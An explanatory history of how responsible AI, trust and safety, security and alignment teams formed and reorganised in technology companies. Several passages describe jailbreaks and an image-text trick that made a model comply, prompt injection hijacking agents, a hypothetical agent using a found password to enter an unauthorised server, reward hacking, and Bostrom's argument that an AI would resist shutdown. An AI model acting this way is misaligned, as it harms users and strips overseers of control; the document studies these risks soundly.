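# How responsible AI, trust and safety, security and alignment teams merged and split inside technology companies

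## The four kinds of team: what each guards against and whom it reports to

Four kinds of team at technology companies now share the work of keeping artificial intelligence (AI) products from doing harm. Responsible AI teams look after the fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects of AI products; people often call their researchers the AI ethics community. Trust and safety teams deal with people who abuse a service to harm others. Security teams protect the company's systems and data against attackers, including any among its own employees. Alignment teams research how to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. The four kinds of team began separately, and companies have since merged, split, cut and moved them many times.

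The arrangement matters most for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, because such harm can fall under several teams at once, or under none. If someone used a chatbot to help build a biological weapon, one team would handle the abusive user, another the model that complied, and a third the protections that failed.

### Four threat models

A threat model states who or what could cause harm, by what route, and to whom. Trust and safety's threat model starts from a user with bad intentions. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) quotes an earlier definition of the field as the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt others, "often using products the way they are designed to work". A stalker, for example, can find his victim through a dating app without hacking it. The abuse varies with the product. *The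 Purpose and Role of T&S Teams*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), gives fraudulent listings as the typical problem of an online marketplace and fake reviews as that of a travel site. The staff's tasks include reviewing reported content, verifying identities, hearing appeals and answering police requests, according to *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a report from the British government's technology department (DSIT). The consultancy Deloitte interviewed 26 leaders in the field for the report, and their teams ranged from 10 people to 40,000, counting outsourced moderators.

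Security teams guard against adversaries. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) breaks a security problem into an asset, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability that lets the adversary reach it. At an AI company, the most valuable asset may be the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies them has the model without the company's protections. An attack harms the company first, then the customers whose data it holds.

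Responsible AI teams guard against harms that can occur without a bad actor. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models gave speakers of African-American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. Nobody attacked those models, and a single user might never notice the difference because it appears only when someone compares many outputs. Responsible AI teams therefore typically carry out fairness reviews, bias audits and harm assessments. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) summarises earlier studies in which managers often overlooked this work and volunteers from minority groups did much of it.

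Alignment teams guard against harm that originates in the model itself. Training may leave a system with aims or habits that nobody chose. These are a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that outperforms its supervisors might resist correction. Lin and colleagues trace the concern to discussions of hypothetical superintelligence in the mid-2000s, and researchers who worry mainly about severe harm from advanced AI are still called the AI safety community. Companies usually distinguish misuse, which is harm a person causes with a model, from misalignment, which is harm from a model pursuing something nobody intended.

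The usual pattern looks like this, though most companies depart from it somewhere.

| | Responsible AI | Trust and safety | Security | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | The product in normal use: skewed data, poor design, careless deployment | People who abuse the service | Outside attackers and insiders | The model's own learned behaviour |
| Victim | People whom the system judges, describes or leaves out | Users, and those whom users target | The company and its customers | Developers and users; in the extreme case, everyone |
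| Time horizon | Months to years after launch | Minutes to weeks | Minutes in an attack; years for a stolen secret | Present models, with an eye to much stronger ones |
| Evidence it trusts | Error rates by group, audits, accounts from affected people | User reports, account histories, abuse trends | Logs, working exploits, traces of entry | Experiments on models, arguments about future systems |
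| Daily tools | Impact assessments, fairness tests, documentation | Written policies, automated detection, review queues, bans | Access controls, encryption, monitoring, staged attacks | Training methods, behavioural tests, study of model internals |
| Typical background | Social science, law, machine learning | Political science, social work, psychology, law, computing | Software and network engineering | Machine learning, mathematics |
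| Usual reporting line | Legal or policy office, or a research division | Operations, legal, or the chief executive | Chief information security officer | Head of research |

Trust and safety staff and people who test language models tend to have different backgrounds. Of the 47 trust and safety professionals whom Shulruff and Menking interviewed, 27 mentioned what they had studied. Eight named political science, six social work or psychology, and five computer science. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use test sets for language models, all with a background in computer science. Both samples are small and self-selected, but a company that asks such people to agree on what counts as a serious harm should still expect the discussion to take time.

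### Shared words with different meanings

The clearest case is red teaming, a term that cybersecurity took from military war games in which officers played the enemy. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes the security exercise as a realistic test of whether an organisation's defenders can detect and respond to a staged attack. Khlaaf observes that in AI the term has come to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs and then updating the model, which does not test defenders' readiness. She would call this boundary testing or stress testing. Her objection has some merit, because a company that reports extensive red teaming may have learned a lot about its model without learning whether its staff would notice an attack.

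AI researchers also use "red teaming" in different senses. Twenty of the 22 participants in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study treated it as a search through an endless space of possible prompts, and judged it by coverage, variety and attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce a failure). The other two treated it as detecting bad content, to be scored against labels fixed in advance. Researchers tended to use the method that matched their earlier training. Fifteen of the participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study is better evidence of how researchers think than of company practice.

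*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team. Microsoft set the team up in 2018 to look for conventional security flaws and ways to fool machine-learning models. It later added what it calls responsible AI harms, such as hate speech and content about self-harm. The testers now play ordinary users who run into a failure by accident as well as attackers who seek one, but they record both in security terms, with an actor, a technique, a weakness and an impact. In one case they laid written instructions over an image, and a model that had refused the same request in plain text complied. They recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training and the impact as the generation of illegal content. This is a workable way to assign social harms to engineers, though it suits a single bad answer much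 better than a slight bias across a million answers.

An alignment researcher may instead use "red teaming" to mean building a situation in which a model has a chance to deceive its supervisors and seeing whether it does. Official language has not narrowed the term. A definition quoted in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) covers discriminatory outputs, unforeseen system behaviour and misuse. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment of the practice.

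"Safety" and "alignment" cause a deeper disagreement. In trust and safety, "safety" means the safety of users from one another. Khlaaf takes her meaning from the engineering of aircraft and power plants, where safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings. On that view, alignment is not a kind of safety, because a system can do what people intend, and so meet its requirements, and still hurt someone. In her example, a self-driving car is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply. She argues that treating alignment and safety as the same thing lets developers declare a product safe because it works as they intended.

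An alignment researcher could answer that developers do intend their systems not to hurt people, and that the difficulty is getting a trained model to adopt any intention reliably. Khlaaf accepts the premise of this reply when she writes that a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Her objection seems right about companies' safety claims but weaker against alignment as a research problem.

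The teams' different uses of "harm" and "incident" have a more practical effect, because they affect who gets woken at night. GitLab's *Trust & Safety Team*, a page from the software company's staff handbook, reserves the urgent label for user abuse that threatens an outage or significant legal, financial or reputational damage to the company. A security team opens an incident when someone may have read, altered or blocked access to something without permission. The dialect bias described above would not qualify under either standard, because it has no clear start and no single complainant. An alignment team may treat one transcript from a laboratory test as a serious event even though no one outside the company was ever at risk.

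### A proposed rule, and two cases that strain it

Lin and colleagues propose using "AI safety" for unintended failure and "AI security" for deliberate attack. They give an example from computer networks. When Alice sends Bob a message, noise on the line may corrupt it. She can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to see whether anything changed. This is useless against an intelligent attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. Lin and colleagues argue that safety and security should be separate fields because accidents and attacks require different tools.

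Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety keeps a system from harming the world, while security protects the system from outside harm. The choice between this rule and the rule of intent hardly matters for a flooded data centre or a stolen password, but it matters a great deal for misuse. If a terrorist gets help from a chatbot, the case falls under security by the rule of intent, because the terrorist acts deliberately, but under safety by the rule of direction, because the harm flows outward from the system.

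Lin and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and place misuse where safety and security overlap, but their table of examples shows that the boundary remains unclear. For chatbots, it lists generating harmful instructions under safety and jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its restrictions, under security. A conversation in which a person talks a model into giving dangerous help fits both entries.

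Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws draw the line between safety and security differently. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a safety bug bounty beside its existing security one (OpenAI, 2026). The safety programme accepts cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent, a model that can act on a computer by itself, even though these attacks are deliberate. Reports of access beyond a user's permissions go to the security programme, and the two teams may reroute reports between them. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's programme in October 2025. It rewards reports of attacks that steal model parameters or change a victim's account or data. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injections (hidden instructions in the text a model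 reads), and asks people to report such content problems through the product itself. Both companies appear to sort reports roughly by what the flaw exposes and which team can fix it, rather than by intent.

The rule is harder to apply when a model behaves like an intruder. Suppose a company assigns an agent to repair software, and the agent finds an employee's password in a file and uses it to enter a server it was not authorized to access. No person meant harm, so by intent this is a safety failure, and Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives among the non-malicious causes. But the server's logs would look much as they do after a break-in by a human attacker, and the measures that could have stopped the agent, such as narrow permissions and monitoring, are a security team's ordinary tools. The rule could still work if the model were treated as the adversary, but that requires attributing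 intentions to it, which is contested. Khlaaf's test doesn't settle the case either, because the agent is a system that did harm and the server is a system that suffered it. OpenAI's safety programme covers a similar case, in which an agent performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale.

### One conversation, four teams

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences between the teams. A user asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and it refuses. He returns with a false story about vaccine research, and after several messages the chatbot gives him advice its developers meant it to withhold.

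The trust and safety team would call this a violation of the usage policy and would start with the account. It would check who the user is, what else he has asked, and whether other accounts show the same pattern. It would measure how many such accounts there are, how long after a message is sent it is detected, and what share of bans the team reverses on appeal. It would suspend the user, look for linked accounts and, if the danger seemed real, contact the police. It would also want a better classifier, a model that labels text (here, as a request for weapons help) so that the company can block or review it. Such classifiers, bans and monitoring are called safeguards.

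The security team would call the user's method a jailbreak, and might then close the ticket. The team measures access, and by most security definitions there was no breach if the user was on his own account and reached no data or systems beyond his permissions. OpenAI's public programme for safety reports from outside researchers also excludes jailbreaks, although the company occasionally runs private campaigns on biological risk.

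The responsible AI team would treat this as a harmful output of a product and ask whether reviewers foresaw it before launch. It would run a large set of test questions and count the dangerous answers. It would also count wrongful refusals, since a clumsy fix could cut off students, doctors and working biologists, and check whether the protection holds in languages other than English. To fix the problem, it might change the conditions of release.

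The alignment team would see trained behaviour that failed to generalise. The developers wanted the model to refuse, but it answered when the request came with a cover story. The team would measure how often the failure recurs when the request is reworded many times, look for signs that the model detected the danger and answered anyway, then retrain it and test again. Some alignment researchers would object that this isn't the kind of misalignment that worries them, because the model was doing what its user asked and not pursuing a goal of its own.

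All four responses are reasonable, but a company could carry out all of them without learning how much the advice would have helped a real attacker. It needs biologists to judge that. Some AI developers have tied such judgments to a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities in a model to required safeguards and security. Someone must also have the authority to hold back a release if the model would give an attacker too much help, so it matters whom each team reports to.

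### Where the teams sit

A central team serves the whole company from outside the product groups, while embedded teams or individual specialists work inside them. TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* describes the tradeoffs in its own field. A central team provides consistent rules, one accountable person and an independent voice in senior meetings, but its colleagues may see it as a cost and an obstacle and stop inviting it to discussions of new products. Embedded staff hear of new products early and can shape their design, but their rules diverge, and they answer to a manager whose own success depends on growth. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees reported similar resentment, frequently describing colleagues who treated them as naysayers or blockers.

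In DSIT's sample, 54% of the leaders described a single central function. All the functions less than three years old were decentralised or divided among several groups. This suggests that companies centralise as they mature, but 26 interviews cannot establish it, and DSIT explicitly makes no claim that its sample is representative. One company with a decentralised arrangement blamed this arrangement for confusion over accountability and escalation, and hoped to centralise.

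A team's reporting line, the chain of managers above it, affects its budget, its access and who can overrule it. TSPA considers it a sign of priority when a trust and safety team reports to the chief executive. Reporting to the chief operating officer ties the team's work closely to the business, but risks safety giving way when it conflicts with revenue. Reporting to the chief legal officer tends to make the team concentrate on compliance and gives it less say over new products. These are practitioners' judgments that TSPA does not support with measurements, but similar reasoning applies to the other kinds of team. An alignment team under the head of research is close to the models and the computing power it needs, but it shares a manager with the people who want to finish the next model. A security team under a chief information security officer usually has firm authority over networks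 and passwords, but much less over what a chatbot may say.

Formal reporting lines also don't show who works together or who can fix the problems a team finds. As TSPA's *Teams and Roles* explains, a data scientist can work daily with an investigations team while reporting to a separate data science manager. Microsoft's AI red team is responsible for finding risks, but the product teams have the resources to fix them. A count of the people on a safety team may miss many who do its work and include others who can only recommend changes.

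### Layoff, dispersal, transfer and merger

News reports that a company has "disbanded" or "restructured" such a team can describe any of four events. In a layoff, people lose their jobs, and their work stops unless someone else takes it on. In a dispersal, the company dissolves the team and moves its staff to other groups. Headcount may not change, but the staff lose their common manager, shared agenda and budget. In a transfer, the whole team moves to a new part of the company. Its members may keep the same desks and projects, but different people set their priorities and can overrule them. In a merger, two or more teams are put under one leader, who decides which team's threat model takes priority when they conflict.

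Reorganisations often combine these. A company may lay off half a team and disperse the rest, or transfer a team in order to merge it with another. Its spokesman can then say that the work continues while a former employee says that the team no longer exists, and both can be telling the truth. Telling the events apart requires knowing how many people left, whether the rest still work together, whom they report to and whether they can still delay a product. Headcount is the easiest to find out, but it can mislead. Ren and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, list reorganisation among the obstacles to responsible AI work. It disrupts institutional memory and working relationships even where every employee keeps a job.

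## Separate beginnings, 1995 to 2017

### eBay, Google and the first moderators

Trust and safety grew out of trade between strangers. Pierre Omidyar started the auction site eBay in 1995 and at first left buyers and sellers to police one another. From February 1996 they could rate each other on a public Feedback Forum, and Omidyar expected bad ratings to drive cheats away. Users soon learned to manipulate the scores by praising friends or ganging up on a seller, and cheated buyers kept quiet for fear of a bad rating in return. eBay began accepting ratings only from people who had traded with each other. It endorsed an outside mediation company in 2000, and in 2005 it opened its own process for complaints about goods that never arrived.

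*From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026) uses company documents to follow this shift at eBay up to 2007. Omidyar had wanted a community that governed itself. Meg Whitman, who became chief executive in 1998, wanted a "well-lit marketplace" with central rules, which suited a public, multinational corporation better. Guarna argues that "Trust and Safety" reconciled the two approaches by presenting the company's control of users as protection for them, and that other large platforms then adopted eBay's practices. According to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, "trust" at eBay meant users' trust in each other and in the company, while "safety" meant keeping users safe. The term spread between 1999 and 2010.

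Other companies arrived at central control through customer service. *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again* (Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci, 2023) describes Tripod, an early host of personal web pages where Zuckerman built the moderation department. Tripod's "abuse" team was part of customer service. Nobody had planned for images of child sexual abuse, and the FBI did not want them by email, so an employee periodically drove them on floppy disks to the nearest field office, 150 miles away. Many of Tripod's programmers came from online communities that made their own rules, but they never seriously considered that model. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci suggest several reasons: thousands of users joined each day, investors wanted proof that a small staff could cope, the company feared lawsuits, and anonymous users no longer had much in common. The paper is partly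 a memoir and these reasons are conjectures, but they fit Guarna's account of eBay fairly well.

The law encouraged central control too. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted, and left them free to remove it. Companies still had to act on copyright complaints and child abuse images. According to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, some teams' close ties to the legal department came from such duties.

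At Google, abuse first looked like an engineering problem. Matt Cutts, who later led the company's work on search spam, recalled having to fight the founders over whether anyone could manipulate its results at all, Search Engine Roundtable reported. His webspam group was part of search quality. Advertising brought click fraud. From 2002 Google charged many advertisers for each click, so competitors could run up an advertiser's bill by clicking its ads, and website owners could earn money by clicking the ads on their own pages. Advertisers sued and won a $90 million settlement, according to InternetNews' *Google Opens Click-Fraud Resource Center*.

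*The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, written by Tuzhilin as an outside expert in 2006, examined Google's defences against invalid clicks. About a dozen engineers wrote filters, and about two dozen people in "spam operations" investigated what the filters missed. A product manager from a separate Trust and Safety Group handled business questions and public relations. Google couldn't publish its definition of an invalid click without helping people evade the filters, so advertisers couldn't check their bills. Google also earned money from any invalid click it failed to catch. Tuzhilin nevertheless found its efforts reasonable. The team mostly learned from attacks that had already succeeded, which he accepted because Google could refund the advertiser. He added that this approach would be unacceptable in detecting terrorism, where the damage is irreversible. The same reservation applies to any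 trust and safety team that later takes on catastrophic misuse.

Social networks turned moderation into an industry. In the summer of 2006, YouTube had a team of ten moderators, called the SQUAD, who worked from a single sheet of instructions. According to Type Investigations (2016), they watched a couple of seconds of each reported video, then clicked one of four buttons: approve, restrict to adults, reject, or reject with a penalty. When the sheet didn't cover a video, they asked themselves whether they could share it with their families.

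Lawyers then turned such instincts into rules. For *The New Governors*, Klonick (2018) interviewed the people who had built these systems and found that American lawyers versed in free-speech law had overseen the policies at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Facebook set up a specialist team of about twelve people in November 2009, five years after its founding. An early draft of its internal rules ran to 15,000 words. The companies added exceptions over time, much as courts do in case law. When a video of a dying Iranian protester broke YouTube's rule on graphic violence in 2009, staff changed the rule within a day because the video mattered politically.

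Moderation affected governments and protest movements, but its status inside companies stayed low. Most of the insiders and experts interviewed by Type Investigations described it as cut off from the rest of the company. According to its article, companies typically dismissed moderation as customer service and paid poorly for it. Twitter's staff respected its trust and safety team, but before 2014 the company had no engineer dedicated to harassment. *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026) reports that by the mid-2010s the largest social networks had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors working on trust and safety.

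### Security gets a chief and a mandate

Most histories credit the bank Citicorp with appointing the first chief information security officer, Steve Katz, in 1995, after intruders tried to move more than $10 million out of customers' accounts. The post made one person responsible for protecting the whole company, but it didn't give that person control over how other departments built things, which a software company's customers depend on.

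In 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's products. A small group called the Secure Windows Initiative had been advising product teams one at a time. Michael Howard, a member of the group, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this worked well but "simply wasn't scalable". In autumn 2001, the team behind .NET, Microsoft's new software platform, stopped development, trained everyone in security and looked for bugs.

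Bill Gates extended the idea to the whole company. In a memo of 15 January 2002, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full, he told employees that when new features conflicted with security, "we need to choose security". The Register was unimpressed that Gates had praised a change to the Outlook email program which, in its view, Microsoft had made only after years of public humiliation. According to USENIX's slide *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, 7,000 programmers were to stop work that February for security training.

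Microsoft then wrote the practice into a Security Development Lifecycle, a set of requirements that products had to meet from design to release. For example, engineers had to think through likely attacks and run tools that search code for flaws. Other divisions complained that the early version was too centred on Windows, and Microsoft adapted it. During layoffs in 2014, the company dissolved the central Trustworthy Computing group and split its staff between the cloud division and the legal department. The lifecycle survived, probably because by then it was a condition of shipping products and no longer depended on one team.

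Even a strong security office had little say over harm that involved no break-in. *Fighting the Forever War*, by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, gives an example from Facebook, where Alex Stamos was chief security officer in 2017. The Russian Internet Research Agency used hundreds of fake accounts and about $100,000 of advertising on Facebook around the 2016 US election. The agency did not need to hack Facebook, but Stamos's team investigated it anyway. When he told the board's audit committee that there was probably more to find, a director berated Mark Zuckerberg and the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, and Sandberg then berated Stamos. Information security and most of the safety teams reported to Sandberg, while product executives decided what Facebook would ship. This is Stamos's own account of the quarrel, but the division of authority he describes would have weakened anyone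 in his job.

Research on attacks against machine learning began with spam, a problem that trust and safety teams knew well. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer rewrites his messages to get past whatever filter he expects. A decade later, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

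Goodfellow and colleagues explained the attack using a simple classifier, which computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker changes every input by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn. An image has many thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see in any one of them can add up to a large change in the score. The researchers argued that neural networks, though not simple sums, behave enough like them for the attack to work.

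*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, a 2016 paper by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, showed that an outsider could copy some commercial models just by sending them queries. Little of this was yet part of a security chief's daily work. Stamos estimated that weak passwords caused far more trouble than novel attacks, and unpatched software was another common problem.

### Fairness research reaches the companies

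Responsible AI came into companies from universities and the press. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 names on two websites that carried Google's advertising. On one of them, names given mostly to Black babies brought up advertisements suggesting an arrest record in 81% to 86% of searches, against 23% to 29% for names given mostly to white babies. She could not tell whether the advertiser had chosen this or Google's system had learned it from people's clicks. The finding was awkward for existing trust and safety and security teams because there might be no abuser or intruder to block.

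In December 2014 Solon Barocas, who studied the ethics of data mining, and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop ran yearly, and a separate conference, now called FAccT, grew out of it in February 2018. Lawyers and social scientists attended alongside computer scientists, a broader mix than in most machine-learning research.

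Public embarrassment brought the subject to executives' attention. In 2015 Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas, and Google apologised. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been rated higher risk. The score's developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

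Both sides could be right. In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in the first and 25 in the second will reoffend. A test flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and three quarters of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 30 reoffenders and 10 others, so it wrongly flags 20% of the 50 people who will not reoffend. In the second it flags 15 reoffenders and 5 others, so it wrongly flags only about 7% of the 75 people who will not reoffend. Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proved that such conflicts are unavoidable when the groups' underlying rates differ, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

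Before an engineer can fix such a fault, someone has to choose which kind of fairness the product should have. Companies initially hired researchers to study that choice. Microsoft's New York laboratory set up a group on fairness and accountability, and Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), some of them at Microsoft, showed that software trained on news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Such researchers could publish findings about their employers' technology, but this did not give them the power to delay a product. Google did not adopt company-wide AI Principles until 2018.

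### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

Alignment work began as a concern about AI systems that did not yet exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the creation of a machine more intelligent than people and soon afterwards to make such a machine safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known account of the concern, *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an extremely capable system could have almost any goal, even a trivial one such as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, it would usually be more likely to achieve it if it acquired resources and prevented people from switching it off. If people gave it the wrong goal, they might therefore be unable to correct the mistake.

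Many machine-learning researchers thought this concern was premature. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The argument depends on an agent that pursues a goal consistently and outperforms the people around it, and no system in 2015 came close. Bostrom's supporters could reply that the lack of such a system was a reason to start early, though it also left them little to experiment on.

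*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed experiments on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that an AI system's designers did not intend. Its six authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They argued that researchers could study accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, and used the example of a cleaning robot that learns from rewards to illustrate five problems.

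1. **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because going straight through is faster and nobody told it to care about vases. Designers can't list everything that matters, so they might penalise any large change to the room. A crude penalty could also lead the robot to stop other people from changing things.
2. **Reward hacking.** If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. OpenAI soon had a real case, in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly and outscored human players without finishing the course.
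3. **Scalable oversight.** The owner could judge the work well by inspecting every room for an hour, but won't. The robot has to learn from a few careful judgments and many cheap signals, such as whether the floor looks clean.
4. **Safe exploration.** A learning robot tries things out, and it should not try a wet mop on an electrical socket. It could practise in simulation, or experiment only where a person can undo the result.
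5. **Distributional shift.** Habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. The robot should notice that its surroundings are unfamiliar and become more cautious.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) traces side effects and reward hacking to a badly chosen objective. Scalable oversight becomes a problem when the objective is sound but impractical to check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause accidents even with a good objective. The paper made alignment respectable among people who dismissed talk of superintelligence, but it said little about systems that understand and deceive their supervisors. It also didn't try to unite the four kinds of work, and left fairness, security and abuse to other researchers as related problems.

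The first company safety groups formed around this time. Co-founder Shane Legg led safety work at DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought in 2014. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, a few months after its launch, and led its safety research. The two groups collaborated on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which addressed scalable oversight. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, a model learned to predict those choices, and an agent learned to behave in ways the model predicted the person would prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI later used this method to turn language models into assistants, which brought alignment researchers much closer to product development than fairness researchers usually were.

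### Money, meetings and jobs by 2017

Companies funded both security teams and trust and safety teams, but only security was an established profession. Its practitioners had university courses, certificates, the Black Hat conference (since 1997) and a recognised route to an executive post. Trust and safety staff came from customer support, law and police work, and learned from colleagues. Their professional association was founded in 2020, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Creating an Academic Discipline in Online Trust & Safety* dates the field's first annual research conference to 2022.

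Fairness and alignment researchers depended more on universities and donors, and the two groups had different donors. In January 2017 a group of foundations and individuals announced $27 million for research on the ethics and governance of AI, including $10 million from the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder. Elon Musk had given $10 million for alignment and related work in 2015. Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, granted OpenAI $30 million in March 2017. Fairness researchers built careers by publishing with lawyers and social scientists, while alignment researchers needed a reputation in machine learning, and many also had personal ties to the small circle around Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

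Inside companies, the groups shared few managers. Twitter's general counsel, Alexander Macgillivray, had also run trust and safety, according to his biography at Data & Society. Microsoft's fairness specialists worked in its research division, and OpenAI's safety group worked beside the people training its models. At Facebook, security and most of the safety teams were under Sandberg, but the AI researchers were under the chief technology officer, so the groups had no common boss below Zuckerberg.

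## Responsible AI becomes a corporate office, 2017 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2021, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Twitter built up responsible AI teams. Microsoft and Google gave theirs a formal role in deciding what the company would sell, which fairness researchers had lacked. Technology companies acknowledged that they had earlier launched chatbots and photo-tagging services with few ethical safeguards and addressed bias or misuse in later updates, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021).

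### Microsoft: a committee, an office and a design team

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within a day users had taught it to repeat hate speech. *Putting principles into practice*, Microsoft's guide for other companies, discusses Tay under privacy and security, as a lesson about attacks on the data a system learns from, though a trust and safety team would have called the users' behaviour abuse.

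In the same year, Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft's research division, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded a committee called Aether, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, gives that date, but Reuters gives 2017. Aether's working groups included engineers, lawyers, ethicists and policy staff, and at first they advised on difficult uses of AI as these came up. In 2019 Microsoft moved the reviews to a new Office of Responsible AI, which also wrote company-wide rules and trained employees, and Aether went back to giving advice. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, came to lead the office.

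The office copied its structure from Microsoft's privacy, security and accessibility programmes (Microsoft, 2021). A central hub set the rules, and "Responsible AI Champs" in engineering and sales teams helped colleagues follow them, on top of their full-time jobs. Ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams tried out the first version of the rules, the Responsible AI Standard, from late 2019. Some struggled with its open-ended questions and asked for concrete requirements and tools. The second version, previewed to employees in early 2021, was to set requirements for every team building AI. The security programme was a sensible model to follow, because its rules had outlasted their central team.

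A third group, Ethics and Society, worked with product designers. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A former employee told Platformer that people read the office's principles and said, "I don't know how this applies," and the team's job was to show them. In its card game Judgment Call, designers wrote imaginary product reviews in the voice of someone the product might hurt. In another exercise, Harms Modeling, they listed possible harms and rated each for severity, impact, frequency and likelihood. In Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the team's leader compared Harms Modeling to security engineers' threat modelling, but conceded it was "more of an art than science". Microsoft closed the team in 2023.

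### Google: an ethics office from trust and safety

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, soon after thousands of employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. It had already begun drafting them in 2017. The principles set seven aims, including avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. They also ruled out four kinds of application, among them weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

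Jen Gennai, a co-author of Google's AI principles, founded the company's Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to apply them. She came from trust and safety, where she had led user research, according to Google's staff profile *Jen Gennai*. She had also founded an "Ethical ML" (machine learning) team within trust and safety, according to her Stanford Law School biography. Google had therefore put some of its fairness work under trust and safety before giving it its own office. The new team started with half a dozen full-time employees. By 2021, hundreds of people from dozens of other teams also took some part in its work, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Google broke up the team in 2024.

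In December 2018 Google also promised an external advisory group. It named the members in March 2019 and dissolved the group just over a week later, after employees objected to one member's views on transgender people and immigration. Google still consulted outside experts on particular products, but it made the decisions itself.

### Facebook: bias before misinformation

Facebook announced an AI ethics team at its developer conference in May 2018, along with Fairness Flow, a tool that compares how well a model works for different groups of people. Engineers first used Fairness Flow to check job recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *Facebook outlines its work on preventing bias in AI*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, whose earlier work had helped Facebook decide what to show its users, took charge of Responsible AI that year and led its technical strategy until September 2021. He later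 worked on catastrophic risk at OpenAI.

Hao (2021), in *He got Facebook hooked on AI*, argued that the team had made no headway against misinformation and hate speech because it had never made them its main focus. In her account, Facebook's leaders steered the team towards reducing bias because this could help the company avoid regulation that might slow its growth, and they weakened or halted other projects against misinformation for the sake of growth. VentureBeat reported in *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient* that Facebook, in a post about Fairness Flow, rejected the suggestion that the team was irrelevant to such problems.

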